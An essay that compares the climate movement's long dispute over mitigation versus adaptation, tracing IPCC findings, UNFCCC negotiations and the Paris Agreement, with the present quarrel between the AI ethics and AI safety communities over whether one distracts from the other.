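# What the climate dispute over mitigation and adaptation can teach the AI ethics and AI safety communities

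## The two disputes and the charge of distraction

Societies can respond to climate change in two broad ways. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Adaptation means changing practices, buildings and institutions so that climate change does less harm. For decades many climate advocates were wary of adaptation because they feared that people who felt prepared for warming would lose interest in preventing it.

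A similar argument now divides people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). The AI ethics community of researchers and advocates focuses on AI's present harms, such as bias, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for. The AI safety community focuses on loss of control over advanced AI and other catastrophes it might cause. Critics in AI ethics often accuse AI safety of drawing attention and money away from people AI is hurting today.

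Both disputes rest on the claim that one risk or response is a distraction, drawing attention or money away from another that needs it more.

### A city and a rising sea

The government of a port city that faces a rising sea can support emission cuts (mitigation), build a sea wall (adaptation), or do both. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research for governments, defines adaptation as adjustment to "actual or expected" climate and its effects. A wall therefore counts as adaptation even if the city finishes it years before the first serious flood.

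The city will need some adaptation whatever the rest of the world does. Global average sea level rose by 15 to 25 centimetres between 1901 and 2018, and it lags behind changes in temperature by decades. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* rates a continued rise through this century as virtually certain, and describes many of the changes in sea level as irreversible for centuries to millennia. Emission cuts can still affect how far the sea eventually rises, which matters because walls can protect the city only up to a point. In the IPCC's terms, the city reaches a soft limit to adaptation when a solution may exist but is out of reach for now, for instance because the city cannot afford a higher wall. It reaches a hard limit when no wall or other measure would keep the risk tolerable. Climate harm that neither mitigation nor adaptation has prevented is called loss and damage. The phrase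 is contested in negotiations under the UNFCCC, the 1992 United Nations climate convention, whose member states meet each year at a conference called a COP.

Mitigation and adaptation also differ in who pays and who benefits. The IPCC (2007) explained that the costs of mitigation are local while its benefits are global. If the port city shuts a coal plant, it bears the expense but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and the effort fails unless most of the large emitters join in. The city also pays for its sea wall, but it gets the benefit itself. This difference is one reason why mitigation has depended on international agreements and national laws, while most adaptation has come from the people and places under threat. The energy, transport, industry, farming and forestry sectors do most of the mitigation, while adaptation involves a much wider range of interests, from water supply and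 public health to tourism and town planning.

The benefits of mitigation also take longer to appear. In 2007 the IPCC expected them to be hardly noticeable until around the middle of the century, whereas adaptation could help at once. The panel's 2021 assessment was a little more encouraging. As ResilienceLinks' *Climate Change* summarizes it, cleaner air would come within years, and temperature trends in low- and high-emission worlds would begin to separate visibly within around 20 years, although many other effects would take longer. Even so, a mayor who faces voters in four years will find the wall easier to defend, as will an economist who applies a discount rate, which gives a benefit less weight the further off it is.

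It remains open whether the two responses compete. In 2007 the IPCC framed this as a question of whether they are substitutes or complements. Two measures are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. If the port city builds a very high wall, each further centimetre of sea-level rise does less damage, so the city gains less from emission cuts, and the wall and the cuts are substitutes. But if the highest wall the city can build holds back one metre of water, emission cuts that keep the rise below a metre make the wall worth building, and the two are complements.

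The physical side effects of adaptation can also help or hinder mitigation. Air conditioning that runs on fossil fuels protects people from heat but adds to emissions, while trees planted on bare hillsides hold the soil and absorb carbon. The IPCC concluded in 2007 that climate policy is not a choice between mitigation and adaptation. Even the strictest emissions cuts would leave several decades of further climate change, and with adaptation alone, the climate would eventually change so much that people could adjust only at very high cost.

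### AI ethics and AI safety

The two AI communities are harder to define than the two climate responses, since they are groups of people with histories and loyalties, and their interests overlap. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He lists the concerns of AI ethics as bias and its effect on social justice, misinformation from faked images and video, privacy, intellectual property, and the energy that AI systems consume. A typical case is a lender's algorithm that gives a woman a lower credit limit than a man with identical qualifications. Researchers in this field compare how systems treat different groups, study the institutions that use them, and press for someone to be accountable. They draw on work in algorithmic fairness, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies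 shape their technologies. Their best-known conference is named for fairness, accountability and transparency.

AI safety has a different central worry, that a system could be capable enough to rival humanity for control and have goals that conflict with human interests. Much of the technical work concerns alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be a user, a company or humanity at large. Many in the field speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described it as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future. People do this work in university groups, in non-profit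 organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, and inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. Critics are suspicious of the work done inside those companies because they see a conflict of interest.

The two communities differ in outlook as well as in subject. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) suggests that the main difference in outlook may be about probability. People in AI safety generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People in AI ethics tend to think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. The two groups also weigh harms differently. People in AI safety lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while people in AI ethics lean towards protecting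 those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely and puts the worst-off first will therefore see a large AI safety budget as waste, while someone with the opposite views will see it as far too small.

Bristow and colleagues warn, however, that the usual descriptions of the two camps are stereotypes. In the published version of their paper, they refer to "two overlapping communities", and some researchers plainly belong to both. The Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* gives the example of Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed a public statement on extinction risk. He has also done research to reveal and reduce algorithmic bias, and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference.

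The labels often given to the concerns of AI ethics ("near-term") and AI safety ("long-term") are both misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination will not go away soon, and calling them near-term can imply that the people who care about them are short-sighted. "Long-term" has become even less accurate. Häggström recalls that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years. He proposed dropping the term. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sets its catastrophes, which include AI systems disempowering humans, only four years ahead. A sea wall lasts much longer than that, and most emission cuts would take longer to show up in the temperature record.

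The names "ethics" and "safety" have stuck, even though each also fits the other community's work. Concern for people not yet born is an ethical position, and bias is a safety issue for someone the police arrest because of a faulty face-recognition match.

### Three claims in one

People who make the charge of distraction seldom say what is being diverted or from whom. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that AI safety distracts "regulators, academics, and funders" from serious current harms. These are different audiences with different resources to give, and newspaper readers and voters are another. It helps to separate three claims.

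One version of the charge holds that when people hear more about one risk or response, they care less about the other. In the climate case the usual mechanism is moral hazard, which means taking less care to prevent a harm because one is protected from its effects. Experimenters also call it risk compensation. Residents who see a sea wall going up may stop asking for emission cuts. But the wall may also make the flood feel real and raise support for cuts, an effect known as risk salience. With AI the feared mechanism is usually simpler, since a warning about extinction protects nobody. The public can worry about only so much, the argument goes, and dramatic stories leave less worry for other risks.

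Another claim is that grants, salaries and talented graduates go to one field when they would otherwise have gone to the other. Whether this is true depends on what would have happened otherwise. If one foundation divides a fixed sum between bias research and alignment research, every dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. If a donor would give to alignment research or not give at all, bias research loses nothing. The IPCC made this point about climate in 2007. It wrote that, seen from far enough away, spending on mitigation appears to reduce the funds for adaptation, "but in reality the actors and budgets involved are different". Two spending totals are therefore not enough to show competition, but the IPCC's point does not cover cases where one ministry or development bank pays for both. Häggström raises another possibility for AI, in which attention to one field makes people take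 the whole subject more seriously and total resources grow enough for both fields to gain.

The remaining claim is that legislators have limited time, and a statute written with one danger in mind may do nothing about another. For example, a law that applies only to the few largest AI models would not cover a small company's hiring software. But a duty to test systems and report failures could serve both camps, and Bristow and colleagues find that they already support many of the same policy proposals.

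Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. After a month of headlines about extinction, readers might lose interest in police use of face recognition while multi-year grants for research on it continue. A foundation might move its money from bias to alignment without voters noticing. A committee with room for one bill might choose the one on catastrophic risk while public worry and research budgets are growing for both present harms and catastrophic risk. Each claim also needs its own evidence, because an opinion experiment cannot show what a funder would have done with its money, and a rising research budget doesn't prove that legislators are paying attention.

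The words "needs it more" add a further judgement, because evidence of diversion would not settle whether the diversion was a mistake. Some diversion may be justified if existential risk from AI is real and close, but if the risk is a fantasy, money spent on it is wasted even if none of it was diverted from other causes. Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, thinks that whether the risk is real is perhaps more crucial than whether crowding out occurs. He is right that nobody can judge the charge fully without taking a view on the risk. But whether diversion happens at all is a separate question, which people who disagree about the risk can investigate together.

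### Two accounts of the climate experience

In August 2026 a climate practitioner published *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay that offers the AI safety community five lessons from the climate movement. Under the heading "We treated adaptation as surrender", the writer recalls that adaptation was for years "close to a dirty word" in climate circles because raising it sounded defeatist. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. The practitioner argues that the movement did not have to choose between absorbing shocks and preventing them, and that treating these as alternatives left adaptation late and underfunded in many of the places that needed it most.

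For the AI side of the comparison, the essay turns to researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research group, who call for societal adaptation to AI. It does not cast AI ethics as the neglected partner. Adaptation here means reducing the harm done by AI systems that already exist or will spread, as opposed to controlling which systems companies build. The researchers argue that control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation would include some of the work of AI ethics, such as protecting people from a biased system already in use. It would also include defending hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks, which is closer to the concerns of AI safety. A lesson about adaptation may therefore apply within AI safety as much as between the two communities.

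The quarrel between those two communities was already familiar. Four years earlier, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) had observed in the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* that AI ethicists and alignment researchers are deeply divided, though they often work on similar problems. According to the Jacobin article, people who worry about existential risk commonly cite climate change in this quarrel, but they use it to make the opposite point from the practitioner. When accused of distraction, they ask whether work on the long-term harms of climate change distracts from work on nearer ones. This reply works only if the listener assumes that it does not. The practitioner remembers a movement in which many people believed the two kinds of work did compete, although they suspected that preparing for the nearer harms was the distraction.

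By 2007 the IPCC was already telling governments that they did not have to choose between mitigation and adaptation, which gives some support to the idea that the climate field saw no conflict between the two. But this was the judgement of a scientific panel, and it is weak evidence of what campaigners believed or where the money went. The practitioner's account is one insider's recollection and contains no funding figures. Adaptation might also have been underfunded for reasons unrelated to any dispute, such as the poverty of the places that needed it most.

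## Why climate advocates resisted adaptation

Adaptation was an accepted part of climate policy before it became a taboo. Resources' *Climate Change Policy Imperatives* notes that a 1989 book on global warming was titled *Greenhouse Warming: Abatement and Adaptation* (abatement is an older word for mitigation). *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming* (Ostrander, 2022) finds the same view in two official reports. In 1990, the IPCC's first assessment said that the climate lags behind emissions, so the world might already be committed to some change. Three years later, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that if climate change was inevitable, so was adaptation. It still considered emission cuts essential but advised people to prepare, especially when dealing with long-lived structures.

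This acceptance of adaptation was shallow. *Framing adaptation to climate change* (Horstmann, 2008) found that the first two IPCC assessments barely addressed adaptation. When the geographer Ian Burton moved into climate research in the 1990s, he alone among his colleagues volunteered to work on it. In the early 2000s, specialists still joked that all the world's adaptation experts could fit in an elevator.

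Al Gore, then a US senator and soon to be vice-president, made the best-known attack on adaptation in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. He called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything a "kind of laziness" and an "arrogant faith" in their ability to react in time. That criticism applies to people who plan to wait until the harm arrives, but not to a city that builds its sea wall twenty years early. Even so, Ostrander thinks Gore's words discouraged the whole field of adaptation.

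In 1997 the geographer Robert Kates described two schools of thought. One wanted to prevent climate change, and the other trusted societies to adapt unaided. Although the two disagreed widely, neither had much reason to ask governments for an adaptation policy. Other researchers later added a third school, the realists, who thought some change was coming and that preparing for it would take deliberate work. Gore belonged with those who wanted prevention, and Burton with the realists. Jesse Ausubel of the Rockefeller University came close to trusting unaided adaptation in 1991, when he argued in *Nature* that societies were becoming less vulnerable to climate as work moved indoors.

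### Fear for emission cuts

Burton remembers colleagues who worked on mitigation telling him that talk of adaptation undermined their case. He sums up their attitude, slightly tongue in cheek, as "You're the enemy." Diplomats reasoned similarly. According to Horstmann, the most important argument against adaptation in the negotiations was that it would weaken support for emission cuts, and a country that raised it seemed to lack discipline about its own emissions. The vocabulary added to the resistance, because "adaptation" suggested resignation, while "limitation", a common word for holding emissions down, suggested action and control.

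In 1998, the social scientists Michael Thompson and Steve Rayner compared this attitude to the religious right's distaste for sex education in schools. In both cases, opponents feared that protection would encourage the dangerous behaviour.

That is a fear of moral hazard, and Burton knew of a real case. In the late 1950s he had learned that levees along American rivers held back moderate floods but gave people a false sense of safety. Sometimes more people moved onto the land behind a new levee, and an exceptional flood could then do more damage than it would have without the levee. Burton concluded that societies needed to study adaptation to avoid doing it badly.

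Climate advocates feared that adaptation would make people lose interest in a distant, shared remedy such as emission cuts. The levee example is evidence only that people take more risk with a hazard they feel protected from, and experimenters tested the advocates' fear only later. In 2006 Lara Hansen, who worked on adaptation for the World Wildlife Fund, showed an audience in Florida a simulated storm surge that left little of the Florida Keys standing except some highway bridges and a cemetery. She recalls hearing afterwards that people in the region had become much more interested in mitigation. One second-hand report is weak evidence, but the advocates' fear also rested mainly on intuition.

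### Adaptation as an argument for delay

Advocates also suspected that opponents of regulation would use adaptation as an excuse to do nothing about emissions. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith, 2010) traces the idea that adaptation might be the easier or cheaper choice to a 1980 letter from the economist Thomas Schelling to the US National Academy of Sciences. A committee led by the physicist William Nierenberg took up the question soon afterwards and concluded in its 1983 report that nobody could yet tell which response would cost more.

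Later writers were less cautious. Bjørn Lomborg asserted in 2001 that radical emission cuts would cost far more than adapting to higher temperatures. In 2006, Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister, called adaptation by far the most cost-effective approach. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, promoted similar arguments.

Most of these examples date from 2001 or later. In the 1980s and 1990s, Ostrander reports, many of the industry lobbies and right-wing groups that attacked climate science would not discuss adaptation, because that would have meant admitting that the planet was warming. The advocates were right that their opponents would one day take up adaptation, but for much of the 1990s they were guarding against an argument that many of those opponents refused to make. The advocates' silence on adaptation also let people like Lomborg define the subject.

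### Liability and money

Rich governments had a different reason to avoid discussing adaptation. Paying for a sea wall in the Maldives might look like an admission that their emissions had made it necessary. The social scientist Lisa Schipper, who attended many of the negotiations, told Ostrander that these governments' response to anything implying responsibility was "Oh, shut that door."

Rich states had reason to worry about the cost of adaptation. The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating bloc of about 43 low-lying and island countries, had proposed that the UNFCCC set up an insurance fund to pay for damage from sea-level rise. The 1992 treaty instead commits developed countries to help particularly vulnerable developing countries meet the costs of adaptation. Governments still disagreed about what this meant. Singh and Bose (2018), in *History and Politics of Climate Change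 Adaptation at the United Nations Framework*, read it as a legal obligation to pay the full cost in grants, whereas in 2008 Horstmann described the payments as voluntary. Singh and Bose, who work for organisations that campaign on behalf of developing countries, blame the slow progress mainly on rich states' unwillingness to pay. Avoiding the subject was a rational way for these states to protect their budgets, but that motive had no bearing on whether adaptation was a good idea.

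Developing countries were divided as well. Large ones seemed to fear that if they accepted generous funding for adaptation, rich states would expect them to make commitments of their own. Oil exporters wanted help adjusting to lower oil sales, and they got this put in the same article of the treaty as help with the effects of climate change. As a result, progress on measures such as flood defences depended on progress on help for oil exporters.

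The most vulnerable states also had reason to fear adaptation. An atoll has few ways to adapt, and a rich country that had paid for a sea wall might claim to have done its share and go on emitting. If island governments had this worry, they dealt with it by asking for both adaptation help and emission cuts. They sought help with adaptation from the start, and in the talks on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, they proposed the first draft text, which called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005.

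### Uncertainty and the Kyoto years

Industrialised countries also argued that nobody knew what to adapt to. Scientists could not predict local effects well or separate them from natural variability, and badly chosen measures might do harm. The problem was real and still unsolved in 2007. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the 21 climate models the IPCC compared that year disagreed about whether summers in most of the American Midwest would become wetter or drier. A farmer there would have had to prepare for both. The models typically divided the world into cells 100 to 500 kilometres wide, but people who build drains and reservoirs need to know what will happen in one town or valley.

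Although such uncertainty is a good reason not to spend heavily on a wall of one exact height, it is a weak reason to postpone adaptation altogether, since many places were badly prepared even for the floods and droughts they already had. It also undermines the claim that adaptation is cheaper than mitigation, because nobody can work out the cost of adjusting to unknown changes. Oreskes and colleagues made this argument and concluded that governments must both control emissions and prepare to adapt.

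Meanwhile, negotiators had little time for anything except emissions. The UNFCCC came into force in 1994, and according to Singh and Bose, the Kyoto talks took up the next few years. At the first COP, in 1995, governments agreed to address adaptation in three stages: studies, then training and planning, and only then funding for measures. In 1998 they approved the second stage but provided no extra money for it. The first dedicated funds came in 2001. A crowded agenda explains some of this delay, but not why governments approved the second stage without funding it.

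### What counts as climate change

Part of the difficulty was how climate change was defined. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy researcher at the University of Colorado, pointed out in *Misdefining “climate change”* (2005) that the IPCC counts any change in climate over time, whatever its cause, while the UNFCCC counts only the change that people cause by altering the atmosphere. To show his students why this matters, he asked them to imagine a world with the same warming and the same damage, but caused by a slightly brighter sun. In every class, someone began by saying that this world would need no climate policy. Another student would then object that people on the coast would still want wind-resistant houses and hurricane insurance.

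Under the UNFCCC's definition, adaptation is necessary only because emissions have changed the climate. It therefore counts as a cost of failed mitigation, and its other benefits are ignored. Pielke found that a 1996 IPCC report discussed the costs and benefits of mitigation but only the costs of adaptation.

Suppose a poor country wants to build a $10 million embankment that will prevent $20 million of flood damage, of which ordinary floods would cause $18 million and human-caused climate change would add $2 million. The embankment saves twice what it costs, but it looks like a waste if only the damage from climate change counts, because it then saves just $2 million.

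The same reasoning made the embankment hard to fund. The Global Environment Facility, which manages money for the UNFCCC, could pay only for the share of a flood project that matched the additional harm from climate change. Here that share is a tenth, or $1 million, so the country would have to find the other $9 million elsewhere. To get even the $1 million, it would have to calculate how much of its future flooding would come from human-caused climate change, which required local projections that many developing countries did not have. The facility also favoured projects with global benefits, and an embankment protects only the people behind it. Pielke quotes an account of the 2004 COP saying that such rules made a fund for the poorest countries almost inaccessible in practice.

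People usually have reasons besides climate change for taking adaptation measures, as they did with this embankment. The IPCC reached that general conclusion in 2007, with very high confidence.

Pielke did not try to explain why the UNFCCC had adopted the narrow definition, but he acknowledged that there might have been a practical reason, since other international bodies already dealt with development and disasters. The definition was also useful to countries that wanted compensation, because a claim against emitters is strongest for harm that emissions have caused, and money for floods of every kind might have looked like ordinary aid. It is therefore a reasonable way to decide what emitters owe, but it was a mistake to use it to decide which defences were worth building.

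### Lifting the taboo

Pielke, Prins, Rayner and colleagues soon brought this argument to a wider audience with a commentary in *Nature* in February 2007. *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* argued that advocates could no longer keep adaptation off the agenda. Emission cuts would take many decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate. Meanwhile, more people were settling on exposed coasts, and developing countries were asking for help.

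The commentary also reversed the charge of distraction, arguing that a preoccupation with emissions was drawing attention away from the main causes of flood risk. In the Philippines, it said, policymakers had begun to acknowledge a projected sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year but were ignoring groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres to more than a decimetre a year. It called for investment in adaptation at least equal to what governments had put into the UNFCCC and the Kyoto Protocol.

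The authors met a good deal of hostility, some of it before the commentary appeared. One of them, Daniel Sarewitz, complained in ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming* that people had portrayed adaptation as "selling out". Pielke (2008), in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, wrote of the "abuse" its supporters received from some quarters. Kloor (2009), in *Adaptation Is Not A "Trap"*, wrote that the climate blogger Joe Romm and many other advocates still regarded talk of adaptation as a bait-and-switch tactic.

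The disagreement became public in March 2008, when a *Los Angeles Times* article described Pielke and several others as heretics and reported that other scientists saw the call to adapt as a potentially dangerous excuse for delay. Pielke replied in *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008) that it was a straw man to suggest that strong support for adaptation ruled out strong support for mitigation. He compared adaptation to healthy eating and exercise, and mitigation to research on heart surgery, and said that nobody thinks the first undercuts the second. A reader answered that he had the comparison backwards. Changing one's habits prevents heart disease, as mitigation prevents climate change, and people may be less willing to change their habits if they expect a surgeon to repair the damage.

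Oreskes and colleagues accepted that Pielke supported both responses, but they did not think his critics were attacking a straw man. They argued that because attention and resources are limited, people can easily read a call for more attention to adaptation as a call for less attention to mitigation. The *Los Angeles Times* reporter had read Pielke this way, writing that Pielke thought it cheaper and more effective to adapt to warming than to fight it. This example shows that readers can misunderstand such an argument, but not that public support for mitigation fell as a result.

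### The case for putting mitigation first

The case for putting mitigation first begins with the limits of adaptation, and does not depend on how readers react. "You can't adapt to melting the Greenland ice sheet," the climatologist Stephen Schneider told the *Los Angeles Times*, and he said the same of extinct species. The World Bank's *It's Adaptation Time* gives the example of coral reefs, which are likely to bleach every year once local warming reaches 2°C. Sea walls do nothing about drought, wildfire or ocean acidification, which is why an essay republished by Resilience called them "the Maginot line of climate change", after the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. Mitigation also makes adaptation easier. The IPCC noted in 2007 that adaptation is more likely to succeed if the climate changes slowly.

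Emissions also accumulate. The same essay, first published as *Mitigation or Adaptation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, estimated that people were adding carbon dioxide to the air about twice as fast as nature could remove it. At that rate, the concentration would keep rising even if emissions held steady. Halting the rise would at first require cutting emissions by about half, and each year of delay would leave more carbon dioxide in the air.

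This makes delay more serious for mitigation than for adaptation. A city that postpones its sea wall for ten years risks a flood in the meantime, but it can still build the wall. It cannot undo ten years of emissions without removing the gas from the air, which is difficult and expensive. Jonathan Gilligan, who debated the point with Pielke on his blog, argued that even an ambitious policy would need around 50 years to reduce emissions significantly. Protecting people in the 22nd and 23rd centuries, who would get most of the benefit, therefore meant starting at once. Those people have no vote, while the residents of a port city can demand their own wall. Campaigners with time for only one cause therefore have good reason to choose mitigation, which has fewer natural supporters.

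These are strong reasons to give mitigation priority, but they do not justify keeping quiet about adaptation. Past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable, and the Kyoto Protocol could not have changed that. The climate scientist Tom Wigley calculated in 1998 that even if every country kept its Kyoto promises, the effect on the climate would be undetectable for many decades. People on exposed coasts would need protection during those decades whatever happened to emissions.

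Dismissing adaptation was also easier to defend at the start of the period than at the end. According to an article in Scientific American, doing so "might have been reasonable in 1988", when there was still time to cut emissions in a measured way. By the late 1990s emissions were still rising, and in 2001 George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States, then the largest emitter, would not implement the Kyoto Protocol. Advocates could no longer hope that silence about adaptation would help keep the country in the agreement.

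## How adaptation gained equal standing in climate treaties

In 2001, the year the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, governments set up the first funds for adaptation at the UN climate conference (COP) in Marrakech. In 2015, adaptation got its own article in the Paris Agreement, the treaty under which almost every country now makes climate pledges. Rich countries accepted each step in between, but they resisted most attempts to turn equal standing into a fixed duty to fund adaptation, and were still resisting at COP31 in November 2026.

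### Marrakech and Nairobi

Governments created three funds at Marrakech. The Least Developed Countries Fund served the countries that the United Nations classes as poorest, and the Special Climate Change Fund served developing countries more widely. The Adaptation Fund, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, was meant to finance concrete projects.

Each of the poorest countries would also draw up a national adaptation programme of action, a list of its most urgent needs. A new expert group would advise these countries, and their fund would pay for drawing up the list and acting on it. According to Singh and Bose, this was when negotiators moved from asking whether countries needed to adapt to asking how. A poor country with a crumbling coast could now put its embankment on an official list and apply to the fund, but the money was hard to get because of the rule that limited payments to the harm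 added by climate change.

Over the next five years governments mostly agreed to study the problem. In 2004 they decided to develop better methods for assessing vulnerability and to collect what countries reported about their adaptation measures. In 2005 they started a work programme on impacts, vulnerability and adaptation, renamed the Nairobi work programme a year later, to help developing countries understand and measure the risks they faced. It grew into a store of shared knowledge. Rich states could support studies without settling who would pay for any sea walls that proved necessary. Even then, governments usually discussed adaptation as part of another subject, such as technology transfer or training.

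### Bali and Cancún

Adaptation's standing changed at the 2007 COP in Bali, where governments agreed on a plan for negotiating what would follow Kyoto's first round of emission targets. The plan made adaptation a separate pillar of the talks, so any new agreement would have to deal with it directly.

At Cancún in 2010, governments agreed to give adaptation the same priority as mitigation. They set up an Adaptation Committee to make adaptation work more coherent, and decided that a significant share of new international adaptation money would go through a new Green Climate Fund. They also asked the poorest countries to write national adaptation plans, which look further ahead than the Marrakech lists. A Marrakech list might include an embankment that a district needed at once, while a national plan could consider whether people should still live there in 2050. A year later, governments invited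 other developing countries to do the same.

The Cancún agreement gave adaptation and mitigation equal priority but set no rule for funding them equally, so a rich government could endorse the principle and still spend most of its climate money on mitigation.

### The Paris Agreement

The negotiators preparing the Paris Agreement replaced bargaining over targets with pledges that each country would write for itself, called nationally determined contributions. Rich states wanted these pledges to cover only emissions, as the Kyoto targets had. Singh and Bose count the dispute over what the pledges should cover among the biggest political fights before the 2015 conference.

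Developing countries largely got what they wanted in Article 3 of the agreement. It commits every country to make and report ambitious efforts across mitigation, adaptation, finance, technology, training and transparency. Much of the wording came from the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group within the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. They wanted each country's pledge to reflect all its obligations, including the money rich countries owed.

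Article 7 of the Paris Agreement set a global goal to increase people's capacity to adapt, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability. African countries had drafted the original version and tied it to the agreement's temperature limits, because more warming requires more adaptation. Article 7 also requires recognition of developing countries' adaptation efforts, so a country that paid for its own embankment could present it as a contribution to the global effort.

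Unlike the temperature goal, the adaptation goal had no numerical target. Good temperature records can show whether the world has warmed by 1.5°C, but in 2015 governments had no agreed way to measure whether it had become less vulnerable. Developing countries had also asked for an assessment of whether rich states were giving enough support. They got a review of adaptation and its funding as part of the global stocktake, a collective assessment held every five years that does not evaluate individual countries.

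Under Article 9, developed countries must still help developing ones with finance, and the money "should aim to achieve a balance" between adaptation and mitigation. "Should" is weaker than "shall" in a treaty, and the article does not define balance. Adaptation therefore gained equal standing in the text without a guaranteed share of the money.

### Why governments changed course

Singh and Bose give the IPCC much of the credit. Its 2001 report, published in the year of the Marrakech conference, set out clear evidence of changing weather and of the need to adapt as well as cut emissions. Its 2007 report, published in the year of the Bali conference, concluded that past emissions had made more extensive adaptation necessary.

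The dates fit, but the basic finding was older. The IPCC warned in 1990 that some further climate change might be unavoidable. *Coming full circle* (Roberts and Huq, 2015) points out that the IPCC's second report, released in 1996, projected that warming would continue beyond 2100 even if greenhouse gas concentrations stabilised before then. Governments had that report when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, but still put off adaptation.

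By 2007 governments also had a decade of disappointing mitigation behind them. Roberts and Huq think the early focus on emissions came partly from a naive belief that cuts would be enough, encouraged by the success of the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. But even if every industrialised country had met its Kyoto target, their combined emissions would have fallen only 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels. The climate scientist Jerry Mahlman said it would take 30 Kyoto Protocols to reduce global warming. Meanwhile, the IPCC raised its projection of warming by 2100 from between 0.9 and 3.5°C in 1996 to between 1.4 and 5.8°C in 2001. Governments probably accepted the science more readily once they could see that mitigation was falling short.

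Visible damage explains less of adaptation's early progress. The hurricanes that Singh and Bose cite wiped out decades of development on Caribbean islands such as Dominica, but they struck in 2017, after adaptation had already gained its place in the Paris Agreement. Disasters mattered more in the later dispute over loss and damage.

Pressure from developing countries was probably the most important reason adaptation gained equal standing in the Paris Agreement. Governments in the UNFCCC decide by consensus and have never agreed on voting rules, so a bloc cannot outvote the rich states but can refuse to sign. But small island states had been asking for help since 1991, so the demand alone cannot explain why it succeeded when it did. By the time of the Paris talks, rich states needed more in return. The Kyoto Protocol had set targets for only 38 industrialised countries, and the US Senate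 had opposed any treaty that demanded nothing of developing ones. The Paris Agreement needed pledges from every country, so developing countries could insist that adaptation be part of them. The IPCC's findings were a good reason to adapt, but whether adaptation belonged in a national pledge was a matter for bargaining.

Environmentalists also changed their minds. In September 2008 *The Economist* quoted Al Gore as saying, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." He said he had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The magazine wrote that environmentalists had long compared adaptation to putting out a fire on the *Titanic*, desirable but less urgent than changing course.

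Gore spoke nine months after Bali, so his reversal cannot have caused the breakthrough there. It may have made the Cancún decision easier by weakening the suspicion that anyone who talked about adaptation had given up on emission cuts. Gore explained his reversal by saying that people needed adaptation, which was just as true in 1992, when he had called faith in it lazy. He did not cite evidence that adaptation leaves support for prevention intact.

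Pielke, who reproduced the quotation on his blog, called it "wonderful news" but warned that Gore's support would not be enough. He wrote that adaptation would remain a poorly funded niche as long as governments tied its funding to carbon emissions.

### Loss and damage

A sea wall cannot help a family whose island has already become uninhabitable. The Alliance of Small Island States proposed its insurance fund for this kind of harm before 1992, but negotiators had no agreed name for it until "loss and damage" entered the Bali plan in 2007. Governments agreed on a work programme at Cancún. After two years of hard argument, they set up the Warsaw International Mechanism for loss and damage in November 2013.

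This time, the negotiators met in Warsaw only days after Typhoon Haiyan had killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. Roberts and Huq wrote that losses once "purely conceptual" had become real, and that governments had begun to realise that neither mitigation nor adaptation had done enough to prevent them.

The old dispute over liability then returned more sharply, because paying for a drowned village looks more like compensation than paying for a sea wall, which can pass for development aid. In Warsaw, governments placed the new mechanism under the Cancún framework on adaptation. Developing countries wanted it to be separate from adaptation, and after what Singh and Bose call a bitter fight, they won Article 8 of the Paris Agreement. In exchange, the decision accompanying the agreement stated that Article 8 gave no basis for liability or compensation.

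The 1992 convention had included a similar bargain over the costs of adaptation. Such bargains make agreement possible but leave payment largely to the payers' goodwill. By 2018 the Warsaw mechanism had made some progress on research and coordination but hardly any on finance. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, again without accepting liability. COP31 produced a fairly limited or procedural outcome on support for countries struck by climate disasters, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

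### The fight over pledges after Paris

Article 3 had seemed to settle that national pledges covered more than emissions. But governments still had to write detailed guidance for the pledges, and in those talks developed countries wanted to discuss only mitigation, arguing that adaptation had its own agenda item. Singh and Bose doubted this, because the same countries did not seem keen to discuss adaptation as part of a pledge under that item either.

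There is a reasonable case for limiting pledges to emissions. Promised emissions cuts can be added up and compared in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the benefits of a sea wall can't be measured that way. A pledge that mixed the two might also let a large emitter present its flood defences as a substitute for cutting emissions, which climate advocates had feared in the 1990s. But a poor country with tiny emissions has little to offer on mitigation, and its main climate effort may be keeping its own people safe. Pledges that covered only emissions would hardly reflect that effort.

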